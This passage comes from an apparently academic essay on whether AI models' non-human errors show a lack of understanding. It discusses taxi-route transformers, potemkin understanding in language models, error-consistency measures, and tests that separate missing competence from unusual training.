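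Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing track of where the taxi is. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. If the pattern for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over, and the network may pick a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. This happens mostly when the taxi is deep into a trip but still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

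These lapses also affect the compression test. In all 94 failed pairs of routes examined, the activations placed both routes at the correct, shared intersection, and the errors arose later in the trip. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of trips completed despite frequent detours from 63% to 72%. This is like telling a lost driver which corner she is on. If she then finds her way, she must already have known the streets. The model improved only partly, so it probably has other weaknesses too.

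The two models trained on shortest routes had a different problem, since most of the map could not be found in them and they did not reliably represent individual streets. On ordinary trips, they still kept some track of location and direction. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the current intersection in more than 90% of examples, although that average could hide poor results at rarely visited intersections. Beckmann and colleagues also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination, and this signal influenced the models' turns.

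The training objective matters as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. It scored 0.71 for compression on the taxi task. When Beckmann and colleagues used this method with random walks, they could recover the intersection after a given turn 95% of the time, compared with 82% for a network of the same size that predicted only turns. They still consider the data the most important factor.

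### When both readings are true

The model trained on noisy shortest routes is much like an English speaker who never learned Mandarin. Researchers looked for a street map in the model and mostly didn't find one, so the absence reading is right that it lacks a map. A network of the same type and size learned an accurate map from random walks, so the training routes are a good explanation of why this model lacks one and fails after a detour.

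The distribution reading also requires that the model otherwise understand its domain. This is nearly true of the random-walk model, which has learned the map but loses track of its location on unusual trips. It is false of the models trained on shortest routes. But all three models make illegal turns when forced off their routes, and no one could tell from one such turn which kind of model made it.

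The random-walk model acquired a map by learning only to predict the next item in a list. It is a counterexample to a broader version of the absence reading, held by some people, which says that no network trained this way can acquire one. A trained model may lack something that another network of the same type can learn, so its errors are evidence about that model and not about every network of its type.

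## Language models that define a concept and misapply it

The street-map models could only output turns, so they could not explain what makes a turn legal. A language model trained on ordinary text can explain a rule, but sometimes it states the rule correctly and then breaks it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this as a sign that the model never understood the rule, because no person would do both.

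In their first example, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, and it answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line of a four-line poem. The first line ended with "out", the second with "frost" and the fourth with "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

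If a pupil had written "soft", we would suspect that he had the rhyme scheme wrong or thought the two words rhymed. GPT-4o's other answers seem to rule out both explanations. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great. They make the most explicit argument that errors humans don't make show a lack of understanding, because they spell out what an exam assumes about the people who take it.

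### Why a short exam can work for people

A teacher can't ask a pupil about every poem, so she asks about a few and infers the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all his haiku wrong in the same way.

To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every text that counts as valid and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, including the correct one. A *keystone set* S is a set of questions, with none to spare, for which

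if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets every question in S right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose that a haiku is any poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people misunderstand this in only three ways. On an exam, they read two poems and say whether each is a haiku.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Unrhymed poem, 5-7-5 | Poem with lines of 6-5-6 |
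|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | Yes | No |
| 5-8-5 | No | No |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, and the first and last lines rhyme | No | No |

People who expect 5-8-5 or a rhyme will misjudge the first poem, and people who only check for a total of 17 syllables will misjudge the second. Anyone who answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second must have the correct interpretation, so the two poems form a keystone set.

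A machine could accept every 5-7-5 poem except those that mention a cat. It would pass the exam, because neither exam poem mentions one, but it would reject a good haiku about a cat. Like someone who means quus by "plus", it would follow a rule that agrees with the correct one on every case in the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it answers a human keystone set correctly but its f differs from f\*.

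"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" shows that a keystone set for people is also a valid test for machines if machines can interpret the concept only in the ways that people can. The stronger claim in its summary, that exams are valid *only* if machines misunderstand concepts as people do, doesn't follow. In the haiku example, no person expects lines of 4, 7 and 5 syllables, but if a machine did, the first poem would expose the mistake. An exam is valid for machines if its questions catch the misreadings that machines have, and we could write such questions if we knew what those misreadings were.

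### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The other nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone for each concept, and the models supplied one in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%).

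The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. In the classification task, the model decided whether something was an example of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed or completed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

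Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is not a plain error rate. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the rate to make guessing score 1:

classification rate = 2 × share of answers that were wrong

The models therefore got about 27% of these questions wrong. (Mancoridis and colleagues give 0.44 in the conference version of the paper, but the rates for the seven models average 0.55 there too.)

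*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that doubling inflates the numbers. The objection is fair if readers take 0.55 for an error rate, but the doubling is meant to correct for guessing. If a model could answer 45% of the questions and guessed on the other 55%, it would get half of its guesses wrong, so doubling its error rate would recover the 55%. The post's corrected table also mistakenly halves the figures for generation and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

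The results differ a good deal between subjects. The next table averages the published rates for the seven models and gives plain percentages of wrong answers.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, two of the models failed every generation task, but the extra conditions were demanding. A task might require a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated number and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can do better unless another does worse). A model could have the concept of Pareto optimality and still make mistakes with the numbers, so the extra conditions may have been an auxiliary factor.

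With the biases, the models usually wrote good examples but were worst at classification. They had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The researchers treated the majority vote of three psychologists as the correct answer, so a model marked wrong may still have agreed with one of them.

The best evidence is that the models got about a quarter of the classification questions wrong in the other two subjects, where they faced no extra conditions and the right answers were less open to dispute.

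### Models that reject their own examples

Someone who mistakenly thinks a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will write poems in that form and later accept them as haiku. To find out whether the models' mistakes were consistent in this way, the researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each text it had written was an example.

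They also devised a more general test using questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five new questions on the same concept, answer them, and write a slightly wrong version of each answer. The same model then graded these answers in new queries, and the researchers counted every unexpected grade as a potemkin. They doubled the rates in both tests; the table shows the rates before doubling.

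| Model | Its own examples judged inconsistently | Unexpected grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| All nine models | 11% | 31% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves on nearly a third of their own examples. In game theory, Claude did so 52% of the time, no better than chance. Yet it correctly classified 79% of the games that economics students wrote for the main benchmark, so it can't have lacked game theory concepts altogether.

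These contradictions don't fit the formal definition well. An interpretation gives each text a single value, but GPT-4o in effect treated the poem with "soft" as valid when it completed the third line and as invalid when it answered the question about rhyme. There is therefore no single f to compare with f\*. This inconsistency is a different failing from that of the machine with the exception for cats, which follows a strange but stable rule.

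DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they almost never contradicted themselves about their own examples. They did much worse at grading, which the LessWrong post's author found puzzling. Grading may have been harder because the models had to notice small, deliberate errors in many subjects. If half the answers contained such an error and a model missed them all, half its grades would differ from the expected ones, even if it applied every concept consistently.

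Mancoridis and colleagues describe the grading result as a lower bound on potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the test misses cases where the model makes the same mistake in both answering and grading. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then graded this answer as wrong.

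Claude made a mistake here, but people also miscount generations even when they understand what a cousin is. The test gives a lower bound on mistakes, and we need a further argument to show that those mistakes come from misunderstanding.

### What an exam can tell us about a machine

The results might suggest both that exams made for people may not be valid tests for machines and that these models do not understand the concepts, but the evidence for the claim about exams is better. A correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. A plausible reason is that definitions of "haiku" appear in many dictionaries, textbooks and websites, so a model trained on such text could learn to reproduce one without learning to do much else with the concept.

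A high score still predicts that the model will do well on more questions of the same kind, but we usually set an exam to predict performance on other tasks.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why that prediction is safer with people. A person who can explain a procedure can usually also carry it out and spot mistakes in it, and the principles she mentions normally guide her work. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support these abilities. The paper cites research on how Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used.

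However, few exams consist only of definitions. The researchers therefore also tried a longer keystone set, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly, and the longer keystone set improved the results only modestly. But ten correct answers is a strict standard. A model that was right 95% of the time would meet it in only

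0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of cases. We still don't know how well a full exam, with a normal pass mark, would predict what these models can do.

### Would people pass?

We need to know how people would do on the same tasks before we can conclude that the models don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues responded to the objection that the tasks were too hard for people with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples to make the point and didn't give the tasks to people. Impressions of what competent people can do are often wrong, like the chess experts' guesses about the shorter mate.

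The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it. Many people could recite, for instance, that a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines of iambic pentameter but struggle to write one line in that metre. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That doubt seems justified for classifying simple examples, but less so for inventing games with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes.

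The lack of human results also weakens the claim about exams. If people often misapply concepts they can define, then a definition is not a keystone for people, and the models' failures are not potemkins as the paper defines them. The models may still be worse than people at applying concepts they can define, but measuring the difference would require testing people on the same tasks.

Another problem is that the formal definition requires f to agree with f\* on every text. A poet might miscount the syllables of one long word and reject a valid haiku. If f records all the answers she would give, it differs from f\*, so by this standard she doesn't have the correct interpretation. A keystone set would then need to include, for every person who ever makes a mistake, at least one text they get wrong, and short exams would no longer work for people either.

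We can sensibly reply that the poet has the right interpretation and just miscounted. But then f describes her competence instead of her answers, and we should allow that some of the models' wrong answers were also slips. We can't tell from one completed poem whether "soft" was a slip, because an error that humans don't share has to be reliable, and GPT-4o might have found a rhyme on the next attempt.

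This doesn't excuse every error, because a model that gets a quarter of simple classification questions wrong after defining the concepts correctly is making more than occasional lapses. If understanding a concept includes being able to recognise new examples of it, these models only partly understood many of the 32 concepts, which is a weaker conclusion than that their understanding was an illusion.

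### Knowing a rule without following it

In reply to the potemkin argument, Queloz and Beckmann say that there was something behind GPT-4o's facade, since the model could explain the scheme and detect the failed rhyme. They think several internal causes could explain the wrong word. The model may have had no mechanism for producing the right rhyme, or it may have had one that stayed inactive, that it misapplied, or that other mechanisms overrode. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these happened.

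Overriding does occur in some models. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of models that made mistakes when balancing parentheses. Strengthening reliable mechanisms inside these models raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% in some cases, so the models must already have contained most of what they needed. Something similar may have happened with the poem. "Soft" sounds quite like "frost" and "lost", so a tendency to echo nearby line endings could have overridden the rhyme scheme, but this is only a guess.

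Their reply doesn't show that GPT-4o understood what it was doing when it completed the poem. Queloz and Beckmann hold that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism controls its output. If some other mechanism chose "soft", GPT-4o doesn't meet that condition for the third line, even if it does for the question about rhyme. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold on the model's behaviour. If a model grasped rhyme schemes accurately but that grasp rarely affected its poems, its understanding would be deep but have little hold.

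Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes the same pattern and also attributes it to faulty execution rather than missing knowledge. Zhang is more pessimistic and thinks the models' architecture limits their ability to apply principles they can state. But errors in particular models can't establish such a limit, as the street-map experiments showed.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend the absence reading more strongly in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that language models continue patterns of text without forming beliefs about the world, and that making the models larger doesn't change this. They trace some errors that no human would make to the way software splits text into chunks called tokens before a model processes it. For example, the software may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist".

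*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses tokens to support the opposite view. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive text as tokens, which are chunks instead of letters, so the error need not reflect any limit on their reasoning. This interpretation seems better. A person who had learned English only from print might rhyme "cough" with "though" and still understand what a rhyme is. Tokens could therefore explain some of the models' mistakes about syllables and rhymes, but probably not the mistake with "soft", because GPT-4o correctly answered that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out".

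Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main claim doesn't depend on such errors. If continuing patterns of text can never amount to understanding, even a model that used all 32 concepts perfectly would not understand them.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published results on the potemkin benchmark for the leading models of 2026, but other tests show similar gaps. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life and scored their answers from 1 to 5. All the models scored higher for comprehending a situation than for working out what it allowed a person to do. The average drop was 24%, but the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, dropped only 5%, from 4.41 to 4.17. The four weakest models dropped by 28% to 37%.

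A drop between those scores suggests that stronger models are better at using what they understand. If the drop came only from an architecture all these models share, we would not expect it to vary so much between them. The drop isn't a potemkin rate, however, because working out what someone can do may be harder than describing the situation.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the rhyme example. Models had to infer the rules of invented physical worlds, and Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed only 6 of 15 attempts. Claude failed twice, both times because it stated the rules correctly and then dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them in a form it could apply. The other two models mostly failed at other stages.

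Models can also fail to notice that a definition is wrong. For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers falsified definitions of technical terms, for instance by removing information, and asked models whether the definitions were correct. Every model missed the problem in 69 of the falsified definitions. In some cases a model that reasons in writing noted the problem and accepted the definition anyway, much as GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme but used "soft" in the poem. In others, the model filled the gap with what it already knew about the term. People do this too when they proofread a familiar text, and someone who reads past a missing word usually knows what it should have been.

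## What the cases share and which tests separate the two readings

Both readings can explain the mistake in each of these cases. A Go program with no general grasp of capture would lose large rings of stones, but so might a program that understood capture well and had hardly ever seen a ring. To choose between the readings, we need evidence that is much more likely under one than under the other.

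### How much an error should change our minds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. We can write it with odds, which here means the probability of the absence reading divided by the probability of the distribution reading:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on the absence reading / chance of the evidence on the distribution reading)

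The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we start with even odds. We think that a program has a 0.9 chance of making some unshared error if it lacks understanding and a 0.8 chance if it only trained on different examples. When we see such an error, the odds become

1 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

which is a probability of 1.125 / 2.125, or 53%, for the absence reading. The error has hardly changed anything. Now suppose we run a further test, and its result had a 0.7 chance on the absence reading and a 0.2 chance on the distribution reading:

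1.125 × 0.7 / 0.2 ≈ 3.94

The probability is now 3.94 / 4.94, or 80%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 30% on the same evidence, so people who agree about every result can still disagree about the program.

How absurd an error looks does not help decide between the two readings. An absurd error is evidence that a learner lacks understanding only if such a learner is more likely to make absurd errors than one with unusual training, and unusual training produces many of them.

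The calculation works only if the two readings exclude each other, so the distribution reading must include the claim that the learner's grasp is otherwise sound. The calculation also ignores partial understanding, so the 80% is only a share of the two readings' combined probability. We can't multiply by 0.9 / 0.8 again each time the error recurs. KataGo lost hundreds of games to the same adversary, but after the first few losses we should expect an unchanging program to keep losing on either reading.

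### Do two learners fail on the same items?

We might hope to learn more by measuring how far a machine's errors differ from human ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called *error consistency*. Two observers classify the same images, and we count how often they agree in the sense of both being right or both being wrong. Accurate observers often agree by chance, so the formula corrects for that:

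κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The value of κ (kappa) is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. For example, if one observer is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, the expected agreement is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If they actually agree on 80% of the images, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.23. Out of 100 images, both would be wrong on five, compared with two if their errors were unrelated.

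Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, like the cat with elephant skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard image network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did (0.066), but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. In most of the experiments, networks of quite different designs agreed with one another more than people did. The networks had all trained on the same photographs, which fits the idea that training examples largely determine a learner's mistakes, but they were also all convolutional.

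The gap between people and machines has persisted. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models and people.

A low κ is evidence that two observers use different strategies, because observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard. This assumes that their errors are reliable, since two archers with identical technique will miss on different shots if small tremors cause their misses. But even when the strategies differ, κ can't show which observer understands the task, because swapping the two observers leaves its value unchanged. The person who adds on paper and the person who uses an abacus could have a κ near zero even though both can add. People also differ a good deal among themselves. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across all 45 pairs of ten people.

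*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measure also has technical limits. Observers with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. With accuracies of 80% and 90%, the maximum is about 0.62, reached when the better observer fails only on images that the other also gets wrong. If one observer makes no mistakes, κ is 0 however the other performs. A value based on 400 images can have a confidence interval about 0.2 wide. Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results and found that the gap between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between models could be due to chance.

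Finally, κ records only whether an answer is right. Two observers who call the same cat an elephant and a teapot count as agreeing.

### Signatures in animal behaviour

Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem, because several mental processes can produce the same behaviour. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two ways of dealing with it. *Success-testing* checks whether an animal can solve a problem. *Signature-testing* looks for the pattern of errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce.

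Some New Caledonian crows, for example, spontaneously drop a stone down a tube onto a platform, which collapses and releases food. They would pass a test of insight that measured only success. But a crow that understood how a falling stone makes the platform collapse should attend to the stone's weight, and *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* reports that the crows did not. Several explanations remain. A crow might be using the stone as a tool to extend its reach and let go when it proves too short. Or it might have learned that touching the platform with its beak brings food, and then extended this to touching it with an object.

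In *Old ideas, new twist*, the philosopher Sepehr Razavi doubts that signature-testing can overcome the strongest version of the problem, and thinks some good earlier studies already used it to narrow down the explanations. The doubt seems reasonable because, as Wittgenstein's number series illustrate, more than one rule fits any finite pattern of answers. But we can decide between the absence and distribution readings without identifying the exact process, as long as we find patterns that are much more likely on one reading than on the other.

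### Six tests

The table lists six tests that can produce such patterns. The entries describe what each reading makes more likely but does not guarantee.

| Test | If the learner lacks a general grasp | If only its training differed |
|---|---|---|
| Match the conditions | The error remains | The error shrinks or disappears |
| Change only the suspected feature | Removing an irrelevant cue ruins ordinary successes | Only cases with the unfamiliar feature go wrong |
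| Train on some variants and test held-out ones | Only the practised variants improve | The held-out variants improve too |
| Allow more time or an explanation | Little changes | The learner can now find the right answer |
| Inspect the mechanism | The relevant structure is missing or unused | The structure produces the right answers but fails in rare cases |
| Put people in the same position | People still avoid the error | People start to make it |

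### Matching the conditions

*Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, warns that the same task is not always the same test for different species. This is also true of people and machines, because an auxiliary factor may affect only one of them. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

One is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, we can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or we can check which one it assigns the higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, which doesn't require them to make a judgement *about* grammar.

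Another explanation for these errors is a limit on computation. A transformer that must answer immediately can do only a fixed number of steps, and some problems need more. The same model may succeed if it writes out its reasoning first.

The third is interference between mechanisms. Researchers trained a small transformer to do arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors until further training removed those answers.

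A dispute about nested sentences shows how much the conditions can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "near the cabinet" separates them. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found that four language models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. When three words like these separated them, the models did worse than chance, so they must have tended to prefer the wrong form. This looks like a clear case of an error that people do not share, and later work by Lakretz and others found that people did better than models on the hard sentences.

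However, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen gave models a similar introduction by putting a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Lampinen also re-examined the human results and found that people, even after training, seem to be near chance the first few times they meet a difficult structure.

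The examples may have taught the models something they had lacked, since a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt even though its network stays the same. To check, researchers could use only examples with shallow nesting and see whether the models still handle deep nesting. But practice may also have taught the people something they had lacked. The original comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that people have an ability with nested sentences that these models lack.

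### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Most people say that if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, did at least as well as the average person on most problems of this kind. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) suggested that GPT-3 might mainly be reproducing its training data, and tested the model on an alphabet in an invented order.

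Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet and were right 75% of the time overall. The models did much worse with the unfamiliar alphabets, and GPT-4 scored 45% overall. People also struggled when problems had an added complication, such as a longer or reversed target, scoring 36% to GPT-3's 33%.

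Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new problems also test counting. The solver has to work out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models count badly. GPT-4's accuracy was similar to people's when it could write and run short programs, which it used only to find the letters' positions. Without them it did significantly worse.

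GPT-4 still got 50 of 120 problems wrong with this help, but 23 of those answers followed a valid alternative rule. For example, one invented alphabet starts x y l k w and later contains the sequence j r q a h. The problem shows x k l y w changing to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Errors of this kind made up 46% of GPT-4's errors and 39% of people's errors in an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study.

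The experiment doesn't isolate counting completely. GPT-4 had instructions to give only its answer when it worked without the programs, but it usually wrote out its reasoning when it had them, which could explain some of the improvement. One group of ten problems, in which GPT-4 had to continue a sequence by skipping a letter, provides better evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 solved the only problem in which it used a program to measure the gap and failed the other nine.

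Lewis and Mitchell's own checks make counting a less convincing explanation for the easier problems, because the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the shuffled alphabet. Their results on digit grids are even harder to explain by counting. They gave people and models a three-by-three grid of digits with one entry missing. When the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time and people 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it hadn't misread the format.

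The error plausibly comes from training, because language models learn by predicting what comes next, and the answer comes next only when the gap is at the end. This explanation wouldn't show that GPT-4 understood the patterns well, because someone who understands a pattern well can use it wherever the gap is. These results concern models from 2022 to early 2024, and later models may do better on both tasks.

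### When to accept an excuse

Critics of explaining failures by auxiliary factors can reasonably worry that there will always be another factor to propose. If counting doesn't explain a failure, the format, the instructions or the memory may, and then no failure could show that a model lacks a competence.

Animal psychology has a precedent. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, discusses the hypothesis that all vertebrates probably have comparable intellectual abilities once we correct for differences in their senses, movements and incentives. If a pigeon fails a test, a supporter of this view can always say that nobody has found the right conditions yet. Zentall treats the hypothesis as a challenge to find them, and reports tests in which pigeons either showed the ability being tested or had biases like people's.

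Someone who can excuse every failure is in effect saying that a competent learner is as likely to fail as an incompetent one. By Bayes' rule, a failure then does not change the odds that the learner is competent. But if both learners are equally likely to fail, they are also equally likely to succeed, so success is not evidence of competence either.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest a limit on excuses. A real auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the competence we are testing. We can add the earlier condition that better circumstances mustn't change what the learner has learned. Anyone who offers an excuse should therefore name the factor, explain why it lies outside the competence, and predict what will happen when we remove it without teaching the task. If the error remains, that excuse has failed, and after several such failures we should expect the next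 excuse to fail too.

By this rule, difficulty with counting is a fairly good excuse for GPT-4's errors. Counting isn't part of making analogies, since we can see that "cold, cool, warm" runs the same way as "one, two, three" without working out any positions, and GPT-4 improved when a program did the counting. The excuse that KataGo had too little time to see the danger to its ring is a poor one, because it still lost most games even with very long searches.

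Sometimes it is hard to say whether a factor lies outside the competence. Memory seems independent of grammar, but a player who can't remember what happened three moves ago will struggle to learn a new game, and remembering moves may be part of learning it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking at where the failure comes from. If it comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes, it isn't auxiliary. KataGo's evaluation of a ring comes from the same network whose evaluations win its other games, so we should count errors in it against the network.

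### Results from the cases

The next table gives a result from the earlier cases for each test, on each side.

| Test | Favours the absence reading | Favours the distribution reading |
|---|---|---|
| Match the conditions | Language models misjudged about a quarter of simple examples of concepts they could define | GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 98.6% on new games with a fuller memory |
| Change only the suspected feature | A Pong agent lost when its opponent stopped following the ball | KataGo judged a position correctly once the ring had a gap |
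| Train on some variants and test held-out ones | AlphaZero solved 2 of 17 positions from a puzzle family it hadn't practised | Children add "-ed" to invented verbs |
| Allow more time or an explanation | Wittgenstein's pupil kept to 1004 after the teacher objected | ELF OpenGo generally made fewer ladder mistakes with more search |
| Inspect the mechanism | A taxi model trained on shortest routes had no full street map | A taxi model trained on random walks had an accurate map but lost its place |
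| Put people in the same position | People improved on most of the altered Atari games | Hiding a game's visual clues made people about eleven times slower |

None of these results is decisive alone. For example, KataGo's success with a broken ring doesn't explain why training on some rings failed to protect it on others.

### Changing the task, the training or the time

It is hard to change one feature of a task without changing others, as with the hidden paddle in Pong and the missing bishops in chess. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is easier to change on its own. In one of Webb's earlier tests, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that it chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. In their own experiments, the order affected GPT-4 but not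 people. Which story comes first has no bearing on which is the better analogy, so at least some of GPT-4's correct choices didn't come from recognizing the analogy.

When a learner succeeds on held-out variants after extra training, the amount of that training affects what we can infer about its earlier ability. If ten examples fix an error everywhere, the learner probably already had most of what it needed, but if the fix takes ten million, it may have learned a new skill.

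Extra time doesn't raise this problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental language model that can repeat part of its internal calculation as many times as we choose before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". If we had allowed only a few repetitions, we might have concluded that the model lacked knowledge of which object has to fit inside the other.

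Still, a program can sometimes find a right answer by brute force, as when a chess search looks far enough ahead to reach the disaster. Success with more time is most informative when the extra work is too small for brute force to explain it. An explanation may give the answer away, so the best one states the principle and leaves the learner to apply it. A Go teacher might remind a student that a group dies when it has no empty points beside it, without mentioning that the group on the board forms a ring.

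### Looking inside without expecting to find a person

Millière and Rathkopf think inspecting the mechanism is the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They also warn that a network may not use information that researchers find in it, which is why the edits to Othello-GPT were important.

Another danger is dismissing any method that isn't the human one. This is mechanistic chauvinism, which Millière and Rathkopf sum up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". GPT-4's programs for finding letters are a good test of whether we make this mistake. Webb and colleagues agree that people don't write code to count the items in a list, but the method was fairly general, since GPT-4 did nearly as well with a second invented alphabet.

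A serious objection to this tolerance is that the human mind may be the right standard, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the human mind is a reasonable place to start looking, but that matching it shouldn't be a condition for passing. Otherwise we would settle by definition whether a machine can have a competence, instead of investigating it.

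This reply seems right for skills with an independent standard of success, such as addition or Go. It is less helpful where the standard is human. For example, whether a remark is supportive depends largely on how people take it, so a model that ignored human reactions would have misunderstood what makes a remark supportive.

### People with the same handicap

To call an error unshared, we have to know how people answer the same questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine tests used to evaluate AI systems. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of these questions concern matters such as humour or morals, where the official answer may be wrong.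 Whether the mistake lies with the people or the official answer, a model marked wrong could be answering as most people would.

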